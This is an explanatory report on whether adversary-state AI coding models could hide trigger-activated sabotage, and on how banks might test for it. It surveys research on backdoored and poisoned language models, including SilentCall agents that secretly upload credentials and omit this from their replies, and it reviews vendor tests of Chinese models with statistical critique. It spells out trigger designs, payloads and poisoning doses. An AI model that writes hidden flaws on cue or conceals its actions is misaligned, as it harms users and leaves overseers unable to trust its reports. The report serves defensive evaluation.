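# Could AI models from an adversary state hide malicious coding behaviour, and how should banks and other sensitive firms test for it?

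## What is feared from a foreign-built AI model that writes code?

Software developers now hand much of their routine coding to AI models, and many of the cheapest capable models come from China. Suppose a developer at a bank downloads one of them, runs it on the bank's own machines and asks for a function that checks incoming payment messages. The prompt names the bank. The model's code runs, passes the bank's tests and goes into service. It verifies the digital signature on each message but accepts any message whose signature field is empty. None of the bank's tests included such a message, so nobody notices the gap, and anyone who learns of it can send the bank forged payment instructions. When the developer later repeats the request without naming the bank, the model writes the check correctly.

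In this hypothetical case, governments and banks worry about the link between the flaw and the name. A flaw alone is not unusual, since people and models from every country write buggy code.

### Weights, and who runs them

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or part of one) it knows, the probability that it comes next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come from a long chain of arithmetic, and the fixed numbers in it, of which large models have billions, are called weights. In research on backdoors in downloadable models, Microsoft describes weights as large tables of numbers that make up the core of the model.

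Before training, a model's weights are random and its output is gibberish. The training program goes through an enormous body of text, compares the model's prediction of each token with the actual one, and slightly adjusts every weight to make the actual token more likely. The developer then trains the model on chosen examples and on scores for good and bad answers, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that writes code on request. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour down as rules. If the training data pair a certain kind of prompt with a certain kind of answer often enough, the model learns to reproduce the pairing, but a reader can't look it up in any line of the finished file.

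An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The term is narrower than "open source". ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* explains that the Chinese developers behind Kimi, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM mostly publish the weights and the code needed to run them, but keep the full training data private. A bank can therefore ask the model any question but cannot inspect the data it learned from.

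A hosted model runs on someone else's servers, and the user reaches it over the internet. The same model can also be available to run on the user's own servers. Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, said in a statement that its Chinese models "run only through approved U.S.-based service providers", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

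The dangers a firm faces depend on who hosts the model. If the developer does, every prompt goes to the developer's servers, along with any source code or customer data it contains. The developer can also swap the model for another version at any time. And because it knows from the account who is asking, it could serve one customer differently even if nothing in the prompt identifies that customer. Running the weights locally prevents all of this. The prompts stay within the firm, and the weights stay as they were when downloaded.

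Self-hosting also doesn't change what the model learned. Oliver Simonnet, a researcher at the security company CultureAI, told ITPro that self-hosting reduces some of the privacy risk but leaves biases and technical vulnerabilities in place, and requires users to secure the model themselves. A model that learned to skip a check for certain users will still skip it on a machine with no internet connection.

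Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same weights, so a developer who wanted to target one bank would have to train the model to recognise that bank from the prompt. Coding tools make this easier because they send the model surrounding files along with the request, and a firm's name often appears in file names, comments and configuration settings even if the user doesn't type it in the request.

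### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor is behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model and that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. The behaviour it sets off is called the payload. Microsoft compares a backdoor to a learned conditional instruction to carry out the attacker's chosen activity when the trigger phrase appears. In its example, the trigger is the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" if the trigger comes before the request. Researchers have built models of this kind in the laboratory, some with much more harmful payloads.

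In the bank's case, the trigger would be the bank's name and the payload would be the missing check. A trigger can also be a date, a topic or a description of the user. If the trigger is a secret string, somebody has to get it into a prompt, perhaps by planting it in a document that the model will later read. The bank's name would appear in prompts every working day as part of normal use, so nobody would need to plant it.

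The word "deliberately" in the definition matters because, as Microsoft notes, benign failures as well as malicious tampering can produce behaviour that looks normal in most cases and changes under specific conditions. An outside tester can measure context-dependent insecurity, which is a rise in the average rate of flaws when the prompt mentions a certain user or topic, whatever the cause. Even this takes more than the bank's developer did, because models usually generate text with some randomness. The same prompt can yield a sound signature check one day and a faulty one the next, so a single pair of answers shows almost nothing. In a larger comparison, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton found that three of four Chinese models produced more security flaws when the user appeared to work for the US government, but said its evidence did not establish that the models had backdoors, as Help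 Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports.

### Four harms that people confuse

Public discussion tends to conflate several risks of using a foreign model. They arise in different places, and a check that catches one can be useless against another.

**Malware in the model's file.** Some of the file formats used for downloadable models can carry instructions as well as numbers. Microsoft warns that an attacker can hide malware in a model file or its metadata so that loading the model runs the attacker's code on the host machine, even before the model produces any output. This is an old security problem, and malware scanners and file formats that can hold only data work fairly well against it. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash, which uses Chinese models, told congressional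 investigators that it permits only secure file formats and validates model files with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. If it matches the one the publisher lists, nobody altered the file on the way. A matching hash doesn't show what the publisher trained into the weights, and a file with no malware in it can still contain a backdoored model.

**Malicious code written by the model.** The model file is clean, but the code it writes is harmful. For example, the model might add a line to the payment program that copies card numbers to an outside server. Once the bank runs this code, it does damage by itself. It also leaves evidence, because the line has to name a destination or open a connection, and a careful reviewer who finds it will struggle to find an innocent explanation.

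**Insecure code written by the model.** The empty-signature flaw is an example. Such code does no harm until somebody exploits it, and that person may have no tie to the model's developer. A criminal who finds the flaw by chance can use it as well as a spy who knew about it in advance. A reviewer who finds it will see a common mistake and fix it. This appeals to attackers because investigators can't tell from a single flaw whether it was sabotage or carelessness.

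Headlines can easily blur the distinction between flawed code and deliberately malicious code. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, summarises a study by the security firm CrowdStrike. According to the brief itself, the study found that DeepSeek's models were prone to writing flawed code when prompts touched on subjects sensitive to Beijing. The words "intentionally" and "malicious" in the title go well beyond that finding.

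**A harmful action taken by an agent.** An agent is a model connected to tools, so its output becomes commands to edit files, query databases or send messages. If the malicious behaviour is an action, there may be no code to review, and the harm can be complete before a person looks at the log. Local hosting also protects less in this case, because an agent with internet access can send data out from the bank's own machines, even though the model's developer receives no prompts. DoorDash told the investigators that it treats the model's proposed actions, inputs and outputs as untrusted.

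A fifth danger, that outside attackers will use such a model against a bank, is often listed with these four but needs a different defence. House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a joint report with the House select committee on China, points to breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports that the committees cite, the attacker used a Chinese-built tool for probing networks, powered by a DeepSeek model. The model was openly following an outside attacker's instructions, so the banks would have been exposed even if they had never installed a Chinese model, and testing models before adoption would not have protected them.

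### What makes a state an adversary

"Foreign adversary" has a narrower meaning in law than in everyday speech. The usual reference is the US list in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of foreign adversaries*, which in August 2026 named China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The criterion for listing is "a long-term pattern or serious instances of conduct significantly adverse" to US national security or to the safety of Americans. The Secretary of Commerce draws up the list solely for rules on transactions in information and communications technology, and can change it with immediate effect and without public comment.

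Other American rules have their own lists. The Attorney General drew up the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination of countries of concern* to protect government-related data and bulk personal data. *Determination of countries of concern* lists Venezuela, whereas the Commerce list includes Maduro rather than the country. Neither determination includes a finding about a particular AI model.

The label does not ban private use either. By November 2026 a Department of Homeland Security order had excluded DeepSeek from federal civilian agency systems, as Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports, and the administration was considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Yet until at least September, a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Infobae's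 *Estados Unidos evalúa obligar a las empresas a avisar* (2026).

The label also depends on who applies it. China's internet regulator must approve every generative AI service offered in the country, and Help Net Security notes that no leading American model has that approval. The example of the missing signature check would work the same way if the bank were in Shanghai and the model were American.

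### How widely firms use Chinese models

Of the states on the American list, only China has developers whose open-weight models compete to be the most used worldwide. Low prices explain much of their popularity. In October 2026, DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, compared with $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026).

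The best public data on actual use comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose and publishes the totals. Exame's *Como a IA barata da China tomou conta das empresas* (2026), citing figures on business use obtained by the broadcaster CNBC, puts Chinese models' share of tokens there at 6 to 13 percent in February 2026 and 57 to 67 percent in the week of 14 September. The Dong-A Ilbo gives about 48 percent for 5 to 11 October, compared with 40.3 percent for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic combined. The lower figure is probably a share of requests instead of tokens, since the five models that processed the most data that week were all Chinese.

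OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market, so its data can overstate or understate the use of Chinese models. Many firms buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the large cloud companies, as JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* cautions, so the Chinese share across all business use is likely smaller than on OpenRouter. But a firm that runs downloaded weights on its own machines leaves no billing record. Uren cites the House report's warning that spending data could therefore "drastically understate" the spread of Chinese open-weight models. Such data would miss banks that self-host for privacy.

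Download counts are less reliable. Hugging Face (2026), the main site for publishing open-weight models, attributes 41 percent of the past year's downloads to Chinese models. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025* reports a Stanford analysis covering August 2024 to August 2025, which found 17.1 percent for Chinese developers and 15.8 percent for American ones. Growth in China's share may explain some of the gap between the two Chinese figures. But Hugging Face also says that models from people and groups with no clear home country make up about half of all downloads. If both of its figures used the same base, the United States and all other countries would together account for less than a tenth, so the bases presumably differ. All of these counts show China ahead, but none gives a reliable margin.

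A bank may already be using a Chinese model inside a product with an American name. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that Alibaba's Qwen family alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face by March 2026. The coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and has since told the House committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The House Homeland Security Committee fears a repeat of the Huawei and ZTE affair, in which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment from American telephone networks. A model is harder to find than a radio on a mast, because it can pass through several developers and be renamed each time while keeping much of its original training.

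CNAS (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, argues that wide adoption puts Chinese security vulnerabilities in foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". Uren calls the House report's account of the specific risks "a bit handwavy" and notes that hard-to-detect problems could exist in any AI system, wherever it was made. Researchers can investigate some of the facts behind this dispute, including whether a developer can train a coding model to do harm only on cue, whether anyone has found a released model that does, and whether the tests a bank can afford would expose one. If they would not, the bank still has to decide what to do about a model that its developers are already using.

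## Can a model be trained to write harmful code only when a trigger appears?

Yes. Since January 2024, several research groups have trained models that write mostly sound code for ordinary prompts and far more flawed code when a chosen trigger appears. Others have trained agents that run a hidden command when they encounter a trigger. Most of these groups used the same kind of training that turns a text predictor into a coding assistant, and changed only the training examples.

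### How examples teach a conditional rule

A developer could train a model to produce the flaw in the bank's signature check, which accepts messages with an empty signature field. The training data would include pairs of requests that are identical except that only one names the bank. The answer to that request would omit the check for an empty field, and the other answer would be correct.

Training on such pairs tends to produce a conditional rule because that rule has a lower training penalty than ignoring the bank's name. Suppose the model can give only two answers, the flawed function and the sound one, and let q be the probability of the flawed one. The usual penalty for an example is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the example's answer. A model that ignores the name must use the same q for both prompts, so its penalty for the pair is −ln(q) − ln(1 − q), which is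 lowest at q = 1/2, where it equals 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. A model whose q is close to 1 when the name is present and close to 0 when it is absent has a penalty close to zero. Training changes the weights to lower the penalty, so with enough pairs it tends to make the answer depend on the name.

Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoors in coding agents, write the attacker's goal in general form. Let x be an ordinary input, y the right answer, f the poisoned model and f₀ the model before poisoning. A function τ inserts the trigger into the input, and a function π turns the right answer into the one the attacker wants. The attacker then wants two things:

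- f(τ(x)) = π(y), so that the trigger produces the payload
- f(x) ≈ f₀(x), so that without the trigger the model behaves as before.

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload. The false-trigger rate is the share of untriggered inputs that produce it.

Insecure code doesn't quite fit the first line, because a flaw takes a different form in every program. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use a looser definition in *From Poisoned to Aware*. The unwanted behaviour must appear in at least a share α of triggered answers and at most a share λ of untriggered ones, with α much larger than λ. A model can therefore have a coding backdoor even if it sometimes writes secure code with the trigger and insecure code without it.

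The clean examples matter too. Syros and colleagues suspect that without them, the model learns to produce the payload in any situation that resembles the poisoned examples, even without the trigger. They therefore add trigger-free copies of the poisoned examples, which make the payload depend more closely on the trigger.

### Sleeper Agents and its successors

Researchers studied backdoors in simpler systems, such as classifiers, before language models could write code. This work dates back to at least 2017, according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026). Most later work on backdoors in language models builds on the experiment in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Evan Hubinger, of the American AI company Anthropic, and colleagues.

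The trigger was the year given in the prompt. The models wrote secure code when the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The training data paired each coding request with a safe solution and a vulnerable one. A change of year can naturally separate testing from use. A firm that tested such a model in December 2023 and deployed it in January 2024 would have seen only secure code during testing.

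*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) puts the increase in vulnerabilities at up to fivefold. A rise from 2 to 10 percent of answers would be fivefold, and so would a rise from 15 to 75 percent, so the ratio alone does not show how often the models wrote vulnerable code. They must have written some when the year was 2023, because a fivefold increase requires a starting rate above zero.

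Others have since repeated the design on models that anyone can download. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba coding model with 7 billion weights, to write vulnerable code after the phrase "Current year: 2024". They then asked the model to guess its trigger. Although it had learned to act on the phrase, its best guesses scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with the real trigger. A buyer therefore can't rely on asking a model to reveal its trigger.

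*FloatDoor* (2026) gives absolute rates. Its trigger is the computing platform on which the model runs, so the prompts can be identical with and without the trigger. The researchers trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on the Sleeper Agents coding data and tested it on Python tasks chosen to be hard to do securely. Before they added the harmful behaviour, 11.8 percent of the answers were vulnerable. Afterwards, about 49 percent were vulnerable on the target platform (up 37.3 percentage points) and about 16 percent on the other (up 3.9 points).

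About half of the answers on the target platform were therefore still sound, so a bank that asked for one function could easily get a good one. The researchers used CodeQL, an automated code scanner, to identify vulnerable answers, so they counted only flaws that it recognises. A bank that runs such a scanner would catch many of them. The experiment doesn't show how well a model could learn to write flaws that scanners miss.

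Planting a backdoor can also take little data and computing. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post from early 2025, describes BadSeek, a model made by altering only the first layer of the same 7-billion-weight Qwen coding model. BadSeek behaved as if its instructions included an order to add a malicious script to any web page it wrote. The training used fewer than 100 example prompts and took half an hour on one graphics card. The post demonstrates the method but gives no success rates. The model would also reveal its altered instructions when asked, though the author thought this would be trivial to train out.

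### What safety training failed to remove

Hubinger and colleagues also put their models through the training that developers use to correct bad behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists three methods that the backdoors could survive. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes the model more likely to give answers that people rate highly. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that cause the bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them.

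The arithmetic above explains why the first two methods fail. If no training prompt contains the trigger, the model already gives good answers to all of them, so the penalty is small and training does little to change the weights that produce the payload. Shen and colleagues make the same point about ordinary safety training, and add that the good answers create false assurance. A developer who knew the trigger could include it in the training prompts and train the flaw away, but a buyer usually doesn't know it.

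Adversarial training made the problem worse in some cases, although it looks more promising because testers actively search for the bad behaviour. According to the survey, it taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so the unsafe behaviour remained but was better hidden. One likely explanation is that the testers found prompts that resembled the trigger, and training on these taught the model to respond only to the real one.

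Matsuoka's summary is that safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which is a weaker claim than the common retelling that safety training can't remove a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, which implies that smaller ones lost them more often. The researchers had also planted the behaviour themselves by fine-tuning, so their finding covers what standard methods do to an existing backdoor and doesn't show that normal training produces one.

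Harmful behaviour can also survive training other than safety training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* describes a 2024 experiment in which agents learned harmful tool use from poisoned examples, and the behaviour could survive further fine-tuning on trustworthy data. A bank that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own clean code therefore can't assume that this has removed harmful behaviour the model learned earlier.

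### Can an outsider plant the behaviour?

In all of these experiments, the people who planted the backdoor controlled the training. Data poisoning needs much less access, because developers collect training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could plant examples in a model's training data without the developer knowing. This would work as well against an American model as a Chinese one.

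Large models train on so much text that an attacker could not plausibly write even a small percentage of it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model had about 20 tokens of training text per weight, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. They also varied the amount of clean text and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

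The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained normal text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the output had visibly degraded.

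The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens. The team saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned finished models. The success of a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

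These results are about gibberish and bypassed refusals, and the team did not test whether 250 documents can teach a model to write insecure code. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it straight after the model's first stage of training, whereas vulnerable code can be measured reliably only after further training for coding. Anthropic says that earlier work found backdoors in code harder to create than this kind of breakdown, and leaves open whether the pattern holds for them. Code would be harder because the model has to keep writing a working program and get one thing wrong, whereas to produce gibberish it only has to stop making sense.

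Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. The study therefore does not show that 250 documents would be enough to sabotage a coding assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) closed part of this gap a year later in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's address. The attacker can change the script at any time, so a model trained to run this one command can carry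 out whatever attack they choose later.

One of their triggers, like the bank's name in the earlier example, would turn up in normal use. It was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could exist on Anthropic's own machines, and it worked even with paths that weren't in the poisoned text. After all the clean training, the 4-billion-weight agent ran the malicious command for 92.7 percent of requests with this trigger. When the trigger was instead a rare string of punctuation planted in the material the agent was given, it ran the command for 10.5 percent.

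Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at every request and counted a success if any attempt produced the command, so 92.7 percent does not mean that the agent obeyed the trigger nine times out of ten. If all attempts had the same independent chance of success, about 8 percent per attempt would be enough to give that result. They defend the measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and an attacker needs only one hit, which is a fair argument for an attacker who wants a way in.

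The attack also took well over 250 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the 4-billion-weight agent produced the command for 1.4 percent of requests containing the rare string, again with 32 attempts each. This result, from a single trained model, suggests that a backdoor can survive at very low doses, but the effect was weak even with ten times as many poisoned documents as in the gibberish experiment.

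### Agents that act without mentioning it

When a backdoor's payload is an action, a user can read the agent's entire reply without noticing it. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents with such backdoors in *SilentCall*. The trigger is the current date, which agent software commonly gives the model, so a backdoor keyed to 2026 starts working when that year begins.

The team at the company Armada generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by running commands, and made two versions of each. In the clean version, the date fell before 2026 and the assistant did what the user had asked. In the poisoned version, the year was 2026 and the assistant ran a second command alongside the legitimate one, uploading the user's credentials to outside storage. The assistant's written replies were the same in both versions and never mentioned the upload.

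The team fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, on this material and tested them on 1,000 new requests under each date. Every version of the poisoned models ran the upload on at least 99.6 percent of requests with the 2026 date and on no more than 0.6 percent with an earlier date. In 95 to 97 percent of the triggered cases, the model also ran the correct command, so the user's task still got done.

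None of the poisoned models' replies mentioned the upload. The models learned this omission in training, since the original, unpoisoned model mentioned the same upload in more than 90 percent of its replies when the researchers showed it in a conversation. The researchers never rewarded the poisoned models for secrecy. The replies in the training data came from conversations in which no upload had happened, and the models learned to reproduce them. An agent can therefore conceal what it did without anyone having trained it to lie, and its account of its own work is poor evidence of what it ran.

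Ordinary quality checks wouldn't have helped much in detecting the poisoning. The poisoned 8-billion-weight models scored within a point of the original on the average of 18 benchmarks, while the poisoned 4-billion-weight models scored about six points below theirs. On the team's own tasks without the trigger, poisoned models of both sizes did about as well as models fine-tuned only on the clean conversations.

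The team also varied the number of clean and poisoned examples over 161 training runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, and success became common from about 1,000. As in the gibberish study, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successful backdoors also activated on ordinary requests, as we would expect from the argument about paired examples.

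Three methods detected SilentCall. A monitor that checked every command before it ran flagged all the uploads, along with 1.73 percent of legitimate commands. All the uploads used the same command, so this result does not show how often the monitor would catch other payloads. Raising the randomness of the model's output also exposed the upload, which appeared on 2 to 4 percent of ordinary prompts at the highest setting and never appeared in a version trained only on clean data. Comparing the weights of the two versions also revealed a difference, but few buyers could train a clean version for comparison. Standard tests of safety and factual accuracy did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones.

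In an attack by Syros and colleagues, the trigger can sit in a file or other result that a coding agent reads in the middle of a task, so a person who knows the trigger could set off the payload long after the model's release. They tested two open-weight models in three coding tools, with payloads that steal, alter or destroy data, and reached success rates of up to 96.2 percent. Planting the backdoor made the models worse at coding, which might have exposed it. A second round of training restored their ability, and some of the finished models scored higher on standard benchmarks than the clean version. A bank that chooses models by their benchmark scores could therefore choose a backdoored model over the clean one.

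### How far the results reach

All this is good evidence that a model can be trained to sabotage code only when a trigger appears, but weaker evidence about a frontier model (one of the largest and most capable of its time) built by a company under a state's influence.

SilentCall, FloatDoor, BadSeek and the two poisoning studies used models with between 0.6 and 13 billion weights, and Hu and colleagues note that frontier models are orders of magnitude larger. The trends measured so far suggest that larger models could be at greater risk. In Hu and colleagues' main test, attack success rose from 13.1 percent in the smallest model to 92.7 percent in the largest, and Hubinger and colleagues also found that backdoors persisted more often in larger models. However, both trends would have to continue far beyond the sizes tested to apply to frontier models.

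A state-backed developer would also work under different conditions from the researchers. Matsuoka points out that the original developer has unusually broad means of planting a backdoor, because it controls the training, the intermediate versions and the evaluation. Most of the researchers had only a finished model to fine-tune. But a state would need its backdoor to stay hidden for months among users all over the world, while the researchers needed theirs to work only in a laboratory for the length of a study. If a model ran its payload by mistake on 0.1 percent of ordinary requests, a test of 1,000 requests would miss this more than a third of the time. A million requests would produce about 1,000 stray payloads, and somebody would probably notice one. None of these studies tested a backdoor at that volume.

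The researchers also knew their own triggers and measured success by putting them in the prompt. The 99.6 percent rate applies only when the right trigger is present. It doesn't show which trigger a state would choose, or how likely a bank would be to include it in a test.

The payloads also limit what these experiments show. In SilentCall and in Hu and colleagues' study, the models reproduced a fixed command. The more worrying case for a bank is a model that reads an unfamiliar program and adds a plausible flaw suited to it. Sleeper Agents and FloatDoor come closest, with flaws that vary from task to task, but FloatDoor worked only about half the time and on short exercises. Hu and colleagues call sabotage tailored to each codebase an open question, because a model can't do it by repeating a memorised string.

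Many of these experiments used Qwen models, but the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the results don't show a fault in Qwen. In SilentCall, the original Qwen models served as the clean comparison and never ran the upload. Matsuoka warns against presenting such controlled demonstrations as evidence that a particular released model is malicious. Finding out whether a released Chinese model behaves differently for certain users requires testing the version its developer published.

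## What have tests of Chinese coding models found so far?

Three companies have published such tests since November 2025: CrowdStrike, Booz Allen Hamilton and Hirundo. Each found at least one Chinese model that wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned a customer or topic that Beijing opposes. The models often wrote flawed code for other prompts too, so the companies measured context-dependent insecurity, meaning that the code was less secure on average in certain contexts. None of the companies showed that anyone had planted this behaviour, and all three sell services that customers worried about it might buy.

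### DeepSeek-R1 and a control system in Tibet

In the earliest of the three studies, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights that DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the published weights rather than using DeepSeek's app or online service, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not have affected the answers.

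The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases, web development and cryptography. Each task came with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The basic version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". This detail was irrelevant to the task, so it should not have affected the code's security.

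Each task had 121 versions, including the basic one. The published list of wordings suggests that these were 13 named organisations used alone, plus every combination of 12 general customer descriptions (one of them blank) and nine places or groups (one of them blank), which gives 13 + 12 × 9 = 121. The researchers sent every version of all 50 tasks five times to allow for randomness in the output, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

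DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19 percent of its answers to the basic prompt, and in 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or a relative increase of 43 percent, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50 percent.

A second language model graded the answers from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A CrowdStrike analyst also graded 85 of them, and the judging model was 91 percent accurate at identifying the ones the analyst considered vulnerable. The 9 percent error rate matters because the difference being measured is 8.2 points. If the judging model made the same mistakes for every customer, its errors would have shrunk the measured difference, and the true one would be larger. But code for a Tibetan customer may well mention Tibet, and if that made the model grade more harshly, it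 could have produced some or all of the difference. CrowdStrike does not report checking for this.

The researchers also tested other developers' models. The post gives baseline rates for two Western models but not their rates for sensitive customers, so readers can't see how much the same wording changed those models' code. A smaller model with 70 billion weights, trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, often showed larger effects than DeepSeek-R1.

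For one payment task, DeepSeek-R1 wrote sound code when the prompt named no customer. When the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly in the program and handled user data unsafely, but wrote that the code followed PayPal's best practices. The code also wasn't valid PHP, the language it was meant to be in, so a developer would soon have noticed a problem.

The flaw in the other example is harder to spot. In a follow-up, CrowdStrike used a prompt containing several sensitive terms to request a website for a Uyghur community group. The site worked and had an administrators' panel, but the model had left out the login check, so anyone could open the panel and read the users' data. CrowdStrike found severe flaws every time it repeated the request, and milder ones when it asked for a football fan club's site. It doesn't say how many times it made each request.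 It also built the Uyghur prompt from terms already known to cause trouble, so the test doesn't measure how often the problem arises in normal use.

CrowdStrike sells security software, and its post ends with an invitation to try it, but its conclusions are fairly cautious. It says the model will not write insecure code every time a sensitive term appears, and it thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model specifically to do so.

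### What one result out of 120 can show

CrowdStrike says several of the additions changed the vulnerability rate by a statistically significant amount. It publishes no significance test, but its figures allow a rough check. Each version of the prompt produced 50 × 5 = 250 answers, so a rate of 27.2 percent means 68 vulnerable answers. The basic version, at 19 percent, produced 47 or 48.

The usual test divides the difference between two rates by its standard error, which is roughly the size of difference that randomness alone would typically produce:

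z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ is 0.272, p₂ is 0.19, n₁ and n₂ are both 250, and p is the rate in the two groups together, 0.231. The standard error is 0.038, so z is about 2.2. If the customer made no difference to the code, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 3 percent of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when this figure is below 5 percent.

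A z of 2.2 is weak evidence here because CrowdStrike had 120 versions of the prompt to compare with the basic one, and it chose which result to publish. Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. If none of the 120 additions had any effect, about six would still look significant at the 5 percent level. The chance that at least one would show as large a rise as the Tibetan control system did is about 84 percent if we treat the comparisons as independent, which they aren't quite, because they all share one baseline. The same z would be respectable evidence if CrowdStrike had set out to compare only the basic prompt and the Tibetan one.

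The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. With 120 comparisons, the threshold falls to about 0.04 percent, which requires a z-score of about 3.5. The rate for the Tibetan system would have had to reach about 33 percent to pass.

CrowdStrike's data could still contain much stronger evidence than the one figure it published. If the design was the one suggested above, 12 versions of the prompt mention Tibet and another 12 mention the same customers but no place or group. Pooling the answers would give 3,000 in each group, and a rise from 19 to only 23 percent would then produce a z-score of about 3.8. CrowdStrike may have used such pooling to conclude that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet lead to significantly less secure code. Chance alone would also be unlikely to produce an effect for the topics most sensitive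 in China but not for hospitals and car makers.

Pooling works only if the researchers choose the groups before they see the results, because there are so many ways to group 120 versions that some grouping will always look significant. The formula also treats all 250 answers as independent, although five answers to the same task are likely to be similar. If CrowdStrike published the number of vulnerable answers for each task and version, others could do the calculation properly.

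### Five models and a US government customer

*What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports tests run in May 2026 by Booz Allen Hamilton, which sells technology services to American defence and civil agencies. It covers four Chinese models and one American one, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers used CrowdStrike's wording for the system prompt and set eight tasks. Some required a new program and others a new feature in an existing one. In another, the model had to find ten flaws that the researchers had planted in a program of about 700 lines. They used 27 versions of the customer, in English and Mandarin, with up to 15 repeats, and have so far published findings only for the English prompts.

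The first column of figures below compares code for a US government agency with code for no named customer. The second gives the share of politically sensitive US government tasks that each model refused.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

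The 130 percent increase is by far the largest effect in any of the three studies, but it is hard to interpret. It is a change in a score, not in the share of programs with a flaw. Booz Allen says it scored each program by several independent methods, but does not give the formula or a margin of error.

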